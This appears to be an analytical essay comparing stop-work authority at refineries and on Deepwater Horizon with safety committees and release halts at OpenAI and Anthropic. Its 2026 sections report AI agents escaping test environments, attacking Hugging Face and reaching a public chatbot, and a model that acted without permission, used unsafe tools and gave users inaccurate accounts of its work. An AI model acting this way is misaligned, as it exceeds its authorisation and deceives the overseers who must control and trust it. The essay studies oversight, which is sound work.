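One reason workers did not use their authority to stop work was that they had to use it during the job, when the pressure to finish is usually greater than at the planning stage. Tosco workers said they felt pressure to do the repair quickly because it was on the refinery's only working crude unit.

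Stop-work authority also depends on how assertive workers are, since stopping a job may mean contradicting a supervisor's direct instructions. On the morning of the fire, the supervisor giving the instructions was the only manager present during the pipe work. An operator who wanted support from someone more senior would have had to break off the argument to find them.

The third reason was cost. Once a job has begun, stopping it can leave contractors and equipment idle. At Avon a crane, a vacuum truck and several contract workers were already at the tower. If Tosco had decided at the planning stage to shut down the unit, it could have arranged for them to come later.

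After the Richmond fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board said that people invoke stop-work authority only when the other safeguards have failed, often during an emergency. It recommended that companies decide in advance which conditions require a shutdown. Staff would then only have to determine whether a leak met those conditions, not argue about how much risk to accept.

This is a strong argument against making stop-work authority the main safeguard, but a weaker one against having it at all. Tosco already had a procedure that required workers to drain a pipe before opening it. For years, staff had sometimes ignored the procedure when the drains were blocked, and neither workers nor supervisors saw this as a serious hazard. Two years before the naphtha fire, an explosion at the same refinery killed one person and injured 46. According to the EPA (1998), the federal environmental regulator,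 operators had not followed emergency procedures that required them to shut down a reactor.

People can therefore ignore a written requirement to shut down as well as a written permission to do so, and when they ignore the requirement, a worker willing to stop the job may be the last safeguard. The Board seems to have accepted this, because in an earlier report on Richmond it recommended that California give refinery workers the authority to stop work they perceived as unsafe and keep it stopped until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened.

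### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to leave Macondo, an exploratory oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well.

Before removing the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas, the crew had to check the seal with a negative pressure test. This involves lowering the pressure inside the well. If the seal is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays at zero. But the pressure in the drill pipe rose repeatedly, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then monitored a second pipe connected to the well, called the kill line. It should have had the same pressure, but no fluid flowed from it for half an hour.

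The two results could not both be right if the pipes were open to the same well. Some of the crew attributed the drill pipe pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud supposedly pressed down on a rubber seal and raised the pressure below it. BP's well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, accepted this. The explanations they accepted were implausible on their face, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. One of the well site leaders still defended the bladder effect in a message to senior engineers less than a week after the blowout. He may have sincerely believed in it, though by then he also had a reason to defend an earlier decision.

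Company officials decided at 8 p.m. that further results justified ending the negative pressure test and carrying on, according to BP's lawyers, quoted in emptywheel's *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010). The Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* says that oil and gas then entered the well undetected, and puts the disaster, which killed eleven workers, at about 9.50 p.m.

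Many people had the authority to stop the job. The well site leaders could have declared the test a failure, and all three companies had stop-work programmes. Petroleum News reports that Transocean's policy required every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident, and that nobody on the rig did so that day.

Many people could halt work on the Deepwater Horizon, but the job did not need sign-off from anyone independent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that although the rig was sending data to shore, apparently no one in authority onshore was required to examine the test results before work continued. Even some managers were unsure what they could decide. One had asked "What is my authority?" in an email after a reorganisation at BP.

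EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* (2011) summarises a federal panel's findings on the stop-work programmes. The panel listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout. But it found no evidence that crew members knew about the multiple anomalies of the previous two days. A worker who knew about only one might reasonably have thought it unimportant.

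The main failure was therefore that people didn't recognise the danger. They had noticed the strange pressure and tested again, but then accepted the wrong explanation. Once they saw what was happening, they closed the blowout preventer, a set of large valves on top of the well, but oil and gas had already passed it (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016). More courage to stop work would have made little difference to people who believed that the well was sealed. They needed somebody who could interpret the test correctly, or a rule against continuing after two conflicting test results.

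### How a written right can shift blame

According to The Militant, all of Tosco's operators had signed a paper saying they had the authority to shut down unsafe work. A company spokeswoman said the operator at Avon had "no excuse for not accepting responsibility for whatever work is under his control", and some workers agreed.

The company argues that because it validly granted the power to stop work, the operator is to blame for not using it. That follows only if the operator could have used the power in practice. An operator who had to defy the maintenance supervisor while a crane and contractors waited faced a much harder choice than a reader would expect from the signed paper.

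The argument also applies to the managers who made it. Supervisors could have stopped the job too, and several had known for days that the pipe would not drain. If people are to blame for not using their authority, those with more authority and less reason to fear using it should get more of the blame. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Federal Investigation of Tosco Refinery Fire Finds Flawed Management Supervision* (2001), Board member Irv Rosenthal said that management had a responsibility to see that work stopped, and that worker error was not a root cause.

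The operator still bears some blame, because he could have refused to sign the permit or told the shift supervisor about the failed attempts to drain the pipe. Either would have been easier than stopping a job in progress. The stop-work policy adds little to that blame.

A policy like Chevron's, which makes stopping unsafe work a duty as well as a right, can more easily shift blame onto employees, because an employee who carries on despite doubts has broken a rule. But the duty can also help an employee who wants to intervene, since "I have to stop this" sounds less like a personal challenge to a supervisor than "I've decided to stop this".

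When three companies each let everyone stop a job, each can also blame the others' employees for not stopping it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP stressed that the accident had multiple causes "involving multiple parties, including Transocean and Halliburton", in a statement printed in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). Halliburton responded to the same federal findings by saying that operational responsibility lay solely with BP, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo report draws mixed response*.

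The courts also placed some of the blame on the companies. Tosco paid $25 million to resolve lawsuits over the Avon fire, according to EHS Today's *Tosco Calif. Oil Refinery Catches Fire*. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the deaths on the Deepwater Horizon. In a civil filing against the company, the Department of Justice (2012) called the pressure test "The Epitome of Gross Negligence". Prosecutors also charged the two well site leaders with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2015. One pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence.

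### What accident reports leave out

| Accident | Did people recognise the danger? | Did anyone object? | Did anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond, 2012 | Partly. Some thought the work unsafe, but nobody knew how thin the pipe was | Yes. Some recommended a shutdown | No |
| Avon, 1999 | Largely. Staff knew that the pipe held naphtha and would not drain | Yes. Operators proposed a shutdown, and one opposed cutting the pipe | No formal order on record, but an operator said the company had overruled him |
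| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | No. The crew noticed the odd pressure but misread it | They questioned the test, then accepted it | No |

None of these accidents is a clear case of managers defying a formal order to stop work. They are therefore better evidence that people may not use their power to stop work than that others would ignore them if they did. But managers at both refineries had rejected objections, so workers there had some reason to expect that an order would fail too.

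The three cases cannot show how often stop-work authority fails. Suppose that workers at one group of refineries safely shut down the unit in 90 of 100 dangerous leaks. If a fifth of the other ten leaks cause fires, there will be two fires. At a second group, workers shut down the unit in only 10 of 100 dangerous leaks, and a fifth of the other 90 cause fires, making 18. Investigators would find that nobody had stopped work before any of the 20 fires, although workers in the first group had used their authority in nine out of ten leaks. To tell the groups apart, investigators would also need to know about the leaks that didn't cause fires.

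Investigators also know the outcome. Knowing that the Richmond pipe burst makes a leak of 40 drips a minute look like an obvious warning. The people who gathered under the pipe had recent measurements that seemed to show it was sound, and their decision to keep the unit running was easier to understand at four o'clock, before the insulation caught fire.

A person who stops a job may never be able to show that stopping was necessary. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run in the well because he was worried about getting a good measurement. EHS Today quotes BP manager John Guide's response: "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". A shutdown at Richmond would have been easier to justify afterwards, because once the pipe was cold, inspectors could have stripped its insulation and measured how little metal was left.

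## Safety bodies at AI developers, on paper and in practice

Chevron and Tosco gave everyone on site the right to stop a job, whereas AI developers give only a few senior people the power to hold back a model. Those people would use it before the public has seen the product. An unreleased model leaves no physical evidence, such as a ruptured pipe, for investigators to examine, so outsiders rely on company documents, interviews and occasional lawsuits, all of which are plentiful in OpenAI's case.

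### The wording of OpenAI's power to halt

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, set up in mid-2024, included Sam Altman and could only make recommendations. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* describes the committee that replaced it that September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were a retired US Army general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat.

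OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that the new committee will, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", with authority to delay a release. The phrase "along with the full board" could mean that the committee can delay a release by itself, or that it needs the agreement of the other directors, who include Altman.

The wording became much stronger in October 2025, when the California Attorney General agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under their memorandum, the committee can "require mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore act without proving that a model has crossed a risk threshold, an advantage that the uneasy employees at Richmond lacked.

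The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business arm's actions on safety and security. With a true approval right, no such action goes ahead until the committee agrees, as with the quality unit at a drug manufacturer. But the right is to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If executives briefed the committee and it occasionally objected, the contract may preserve only that. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the relevant wording of the contract nor the board resolution behind the committee's authority, and has not explained which actions count as "safety and security".

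A few days after the agreement, Kolter described the power more modestly. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports him saying that the committee could do things like "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

| Description | What the committee can do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
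| OpenAI's announcement, September 2024 | Delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns | Whether the full board must agree |
| Memorandum with California, October 2025 | Require safeguards or halt a release, and approve actions on safety and security | Which actions need approval, and whether approval comes first |
| Kolter's interview, November 2025 | Request a delay until the company takes certain measures | What happens if the company refuses |

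Kolter may just have been polite. A chair who can order a delay would normally ask for one first, and "things like" suggests he was giving an example, not a full list. But he may have been describing how the arrangement works in practice, with the committee asking and the executives deciding. It would be possible to tell which only if an executive refused a request.

O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, said at the time that nobody yet knew whether the commitments would be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

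### Two requests for a delay

Six months later, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported the same number from the courtroom. Kolter said the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, and that this had also delayed the model. He recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

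Like the software reviewer's call for one more test, these requests for information would not show up in a count of formal halts.

The two requests are weaker evidence of the committee's authority if a powerless committee would also have got its way. Suppose a committee with real power would halt 1 release in 20, and executives would let a powerless one halt 1 in 100. Two halts in 40 releases would then be about five times as likely if the committee has real power, and would raise an observer's confidence that it does from 50 to about 84 per cent. But if executives would also let a powerless committee halt 1 release in 20, provided the delays were short and inexpensive, the two halts would leave the observer's confidence at 50 per cent.

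Kolter did not say in his public testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. Without these details, the lack of pushback could mean either that executives defer to the committee or that it asks only for delays they would accept anyway. Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, since OpenAI was defending itself against a claim that it had abandoned its mission. But he would have taken a considerable risk by inventing two formal requests, because such requests normally leave written records.

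### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI's safety committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The company then halted some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

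A written rule was part of the reason OpenAI slowed its forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

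The rule did not settle when work could resume. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, so the existing version had no safeguards for such models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without making the update. This left its managers to judge which safeguards were enough, much as the group under the pipe at Richmond had to judge whether a leak was bad enough.

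The framework, last revised in April 2025, also predates the memorandum with California. Not For Private Gain criticises the framework for not reflecting the committee's power to require safeguards, including a halt to a release. An engineer who consulted the framework would therefore not find this power, which OpenAI had confirmed to the attorney general. On Searle's account, such omissions can weaken a status.

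Another training incident followed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

In August OpenAI had given its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind was a false alarm. If they could not, they were "expected to pause the activity". This is close to what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended after the Richmond fire, since under the rule staff know in advance when to stop. If the September alert was of the most serious kind, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allowed, though they did stop the run. They may have classed the alert as less serious at first.

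OpenAI then paused training and evaluations of its most powerful models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

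On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the first Astra model. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI's safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

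Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company delayed a new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, because the model was also less inclined than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the delay followed concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

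These reports attribute the findings to safety staff and the decision to "OpenAI", without naming who made it. Under the company's usual procedure, the chief executive or a delegate would decide after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group. Neither CBS News' report nor Beaumont's mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which might have required the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

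In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. But he said that outsiders needed a way to determine how companies make such decisions, which should not depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

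### Whether a halt by management is evidence for the committee

OpenAI's executives had several reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, whether or not they expected the committee to object. Someone defending the committee could call the decision an anticipated reaction, but the executives' own safety staff had found faults in the model, the company was under investigation in California, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Fortune (2026) had already remarked that month that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more safety-conscious, while both reportedly prepared to sell shares to the public.

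The executives had so many reasons to hold the model back that they might well have done so without a committee. If the chance of their holding it back was 60 per cent with a committee that has real power, and 50 per cent with one that has none, an observer who started at even odds would become only about 55 per cent confident that the power is real after learning of the decision. An email in which an executive argued for an October release and gave way because "Zico's committee won't approve it" would be strong evidence of real power.

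The committee's authority is tested only when it disagrees with the executives. As long as the executives stop dangerous releases themselves, the committee never has to overrule them. This is good for the public while it lasts, but outsiders cannot tell what would happen if the executives wanted to release a model that the committee considered dangerous and it tried to stop them.

The halts are better evidence of how the engineers would behave. OpenAI's staff stopped expensive work when told to, so the main risk to a committee order is probably not that the release teams would refuse it. But management apparently gave the orders in August and September. If the committee gave an order that Altman opposed, the engineers would have to choose between them. They faced a similar choice in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave with him.

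The events of 2026 also show a limit of the committee's best-defined power, which is to halt the release of a model. The July attack and the September incident both happened during training or testing, when no customer had the model, so blocking every dangerous release might not have prevented either of them.

The committee may have other, broader powers. It oversees "model development" as well as deployment, and its approval right covers the business arm's actions on safety and security, which arguably include resuming a dangerous test. If the contract reads that way, the committee could have kept OpenAI's largest training run on hold in August, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

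### What reaches the committee

The committee's four members are part-time directors. According to Lopatto and Field, about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over staff who know far more than its members do. It will often have to accept what the staff propose unless it can make them produce evidence.

The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend all the business arm's board meetings and to receive any information its directors get about AI safety. This right covers only what the directors receive, so a warning that never reached them would not reach Kolter either. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the business arm must provide the non-profit with the people and resources it reasonably needs.

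Most of the committee's members also sit on the board of the business arm. Kolter is the only director of the non-profit who does not. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the memorandum with California both give OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one other director serves only the non-profit. By September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one. Its two newest directors had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

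On paper, this overlap should matter less for safety than for other subjects, because the business arm's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. But directors who also discuss share sales may find it hard to set those interests aside. Kolter is also the only colleague outside the company's board with whom the committee's members can discuss whether the company is misleading them.

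In May, Kolter listed the preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, among OpenAI's safety groups. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI disputed this the next day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

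The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still existed. For the committee, whether someone still combines the separate assessments matters more than the team's name. A model might pose a tolerable risk in each area but a serious one overall, for example if it could both find a software flaw and conceal that it had exploited it. According to OpenAI, Jain could combine the assessments, but Constantin thought that no single team still had an overall view of the risks.

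### A letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they explained that they were writing to the bodies that had oversight of safety, and that their dismissal bore directly on it.

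The letter answers several accusations circulating about the three. All of them denied being the source of an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their work. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and said OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work as it went along. Mikita Balesni had discussed limits on unmonitorable AI with people at other companies, and said he had kept directors and senior executives informed.

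The third accusation concerned an executive's email. Jasmine Wang said she had received access so she could help with recruitment, and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department had not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

These explanations come from the employees, who had obvious reasons to defend themselves. Companies can have good grounds for dismissing people who mishandle confidential information, including people who do valuable safety work. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff no longer knew where the limits were, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier could now get them fired. An employee who believes this may keep quiet about a danger even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

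Such silence would weaken the committee even if its formal powers stayed the same. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to give independent auditors the access that Altman had promised in September, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. The committee could probably act on the last request, since it oversees model development, but it is less clear whether it could protect an employee from dismissal. The published descriptions of its authority don't mention staff, so a researcher who wants to warn Kolter has to trust him to act against any retaliation without knowing whether he could.

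### California's view of OpenAI's oversight

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", despite having assured the public of constant oversight. It also alleges that staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

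In these passages, "oversight" mainly means watching what the agents do, a job for engineers and monitoring software. The allegations still concern the committee indirectly, because it is supposed to oversee the company's safety practices. If OpenAI repeatedly broke its own policies, the committee may not have known, or may have known and done too little. Eighty incidents would be troubling either way, though some may have been minor.

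Before California sued, OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A court may reject the allegations in the complaint.

The state also says that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" its investigation, although the 2025 memorandum entitled the attorney general to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and timely information about its operations. An outside authority can have much the same difficulty as a board committee in finding out what a company is doing, but it can also sue, as California has done. One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit to which the committee belongs. The suit casts doubt on the committee's past work, but it may also strengthen the committee's authority,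 because OpenAI's executives now have more reason to worry about what California would do if they overrode the committee.

### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most powerful models before release. At the 2026 trial, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 with users in India before the board had reviewed it.

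*The New York Times* had reported the claim in 2024, attributing it to Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee. Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous but, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. That comparison helped OpenAI's case against Musk but has no bearing on whether the board worked.

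Campbell criticised OpenAI's procedures, and Courthouse News reported that two former directors had also described raising concerns about them. According to Piedmont Exedra, each of the three witnesses the jury heard that day suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

The Indian test differs from a case in which a board fails to use its power to halt. Nobody had asked the board for a decision, so its members' courage was not at issue. Because the test required the board's approval, going ahead without it was a breach that outsiders could later identify. If the board had held only a power to halt, the test would have looked like one more release to which nobody had objected.

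The breach's implications for more dangerous models are less clear. Asking for a review would have delayed Microsoft only a little, perhaps a few weeks, so skipping it suggests that the board had little control over the people running the tests. But they may have skipped it because the tests were small and seemed harmless, or because they didn't think a small test counted as a deployment. If so, they might take more care with a model that frightened them. Campbell's concern about precedent applies either way, because each team that goes ahead without approval gives the next team less reason to expect others to wait for approval.

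The board also had to work across two companies. OpenAI employees could not give orders to Microsoft's engineers, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Even if the board had learned of the test in time, its members from OpenAI would have had to weigh a small breach against their company's most important commercial relationship.

### Releases and pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for developing more dangerous models. In the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, then informed the board and a separate body of trustees. If both had to agree, the officer could block a release by refusing. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the role in 2024. As a founder, he is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee,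 but he also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

Until February 2026 the officer could also point to the company's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Time* magazine reported that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed the company was ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions require judgement. Under the old pledge, an officer who wanted to stop could argue that the safeguards were not ready, which is largely a technical matter. Now the officer might also have to persuade colleagues who are worried about falling behind that Anthropic is ahead.

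A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models a few months later. But any company in a close race can make this argument at any time, including when its own model is the most dangerous one. A pledge that allows this exception will rarely bind a company when pausing would hurt its business.

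Fortune reported that by 2 September 2026 Anthropic had nevertheless paused some training in connection with a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had mentioned a pause in work only at OpenAI, although it reported that both companies were taking measures such as slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first. Anthropic's pause shows that its managers may stop work without a binding pledge, but they could end such a pause as easily as they began it.

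### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has less direct power. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors, and their share is designed to grow to a majority. The trustees cannot halt a release themselves. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to rely on their elected directors to instruct or replace the chief executive.

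The trustees have used their power to elect directors. They chose Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trustees' power to elect directors works in practice, but they are weaker evidence of control over safety. Both men are experienced executives whom many technology companies would welcome, and management had no obvious reason to oppose either. Electing a director whom the chief executive had tried to keep out would be stronger evidence of that control.

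Replacing directors is also slow. The trustees would have to learn about a dangerous release, agree on what to do and find candidates willing to confront the company's management, and the release might be only days away. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the more direct power to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it but could not make the dismissal last. Elections may do more good well before a dangerous release is planned, by producing a board that executives expect to object to one.

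In 2023 Anthropic said that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without them. The required majority was to rise as the trustees gained the right to elect more directors. In Hohfeld's terms, the trustees have an immunity against the chief executive and a bare majority of shareholders, but not against nearly united shareholders. Shareholders have little reason to unite against trustees who elect well-regarded executives, but they would have much more if a board chosen by the trustees held back the company's most valuable model.

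## What makes a written stopping power usable

A company can amend its charter to make a halt easier to order and more likely to hold, though this won't make the reviewer braver. Investigators, unions and legislators have proposed five features for this purpose: criteria set in advance, required sign-off, independence from the people under review, protection from reprisal, and regular use. The best evidence for them comes from outside AI, and some of it is limited.

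### Criteria set in advance

After the Richmond fire, Chevron wrote a protocol for responding to leaks. How much such a protocol helps depends on the conditions it names.

At Richmond, a rule requiring a shutdown whenever staff could not isolate a leak and had no measurement from the leaking section would have applied almost as soon as the operator found the puddle, because missing information would have been a reason to stop. A rule requiring a shutdown whenever a pipe was too thin would not have helped, since the group believed the pipe was thick enough. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, their evidence was a measurement of a nearby elbow, whose steel contained more silicon and so corroded more slowly. The leaking section was in fact so thin that clamping it was probably never a real option.

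Criteria can also make people collect information they would otherwise overlook. The plan responders drew up before approaching the pipe recorded its pressure as a hazard but left out its temperature. If the form had included a field for temperature, somebody might have corrected the firefighters who thought the oil was about 130°F.

Hospitals tested a similar idea more rigorously in MERIT, a randomised trial of 23 Australian hospitals published in *The Lancet* in 2005. Twelve of the hospitals, chosen at random, introduced a medical emergency team that any member of staff could call if a patient met a listed criterion, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140, or if they were seriously worried about the patient. Staff in these hospitals called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 times in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of unexpected deaths, cardiac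 arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care was not significantly lower, and many patients met a criterion without anyone making a call. The trial also can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of having a team that came when called.

People do not always follow precise criteria. An airline's limits for a stable approach are about as exact as such rules can be, yet pilots who exceed them usually land anyway. Criteria also cover only the dangers their writers foresaw, and people may assume that anything the criteria omit is safe. OpenAI's memorandum with California avoids this problem by letting the safety committee halt a release even if it meets every threshold.

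### When silence stops the work

Under a sign-off rule, a release waits until the reviewer approves it, so it cannot go ahead just because the reviewer is ill, overworked or undecided.

Suppose 2 of the software company's 40 releases are dangerous, and the reviewer has time to examine only 10, chosen at random. If the reviewer only has the power to halt releases, the other 30 go out unexamined, including 1.5 dangerous ones on average. If every release needs the reviewer's sign-off, those 30 wait, and the delay gives the teams a reason to supply clear evidence and to ask the company for a second reviewer.

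In 1962 the default in American drug law changed from approval to refusal. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Because silence meant approval, she had to keep declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale.

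Kelsey showed that a power to object can work if its holder is persistent and her superiors support her. After 1962, a reviewer with doubts no longer had to object every 60 days.

The obvious drawback of a sign-off rule is delay. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since a 1962 law introduced such a rule, and he blamed the law. But the law also began to require proof that drugs worked, so the fall doesn't show the effect of the sign-off rule alone.

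A sign-off can also become routine. If the reviewer clears the backlog by approving all 30 waiting releases unread, the same 1.5 dangerous ones still go out on average, now with the reviewer's signature. Something similar happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case is a document that argues from evidence that equipment is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

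Chevron had also completed a required review of the Richmond pipe, in 2006. Its own staff recommended replacing all of the pipe with a more corrosion-resistant material, but the company limited the replacement to a small section, and the part that later burst stayed in service. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the regulation required companies to carry out such reviews, but not to act effectively on the recommendations. It contrasted this with Britain, Australia and Norway, where operators of hazardous sites must show the regulator that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. That approach puts the burden of proof on the operator, but the Nimrod case shows that someone still has to read the operator's argument sceptically.

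Requiring sign-off also puts pressure on whoever has to sign. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA wanted the company's recommendation in writing. After NASA managers criticised the engineers' evidence, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the advice. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. One of the Thiokol managers later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, rather than prove it was safe as they normally did. A sign-off rule gives little protection if those who want to proceed can find someone else to sign.

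### Money, information and rank

Thiokol depended on NASA for business. A reviewer whose budget comes from the team under review is dependent in a similar way, and may also learn only what that team chooses to pass on.

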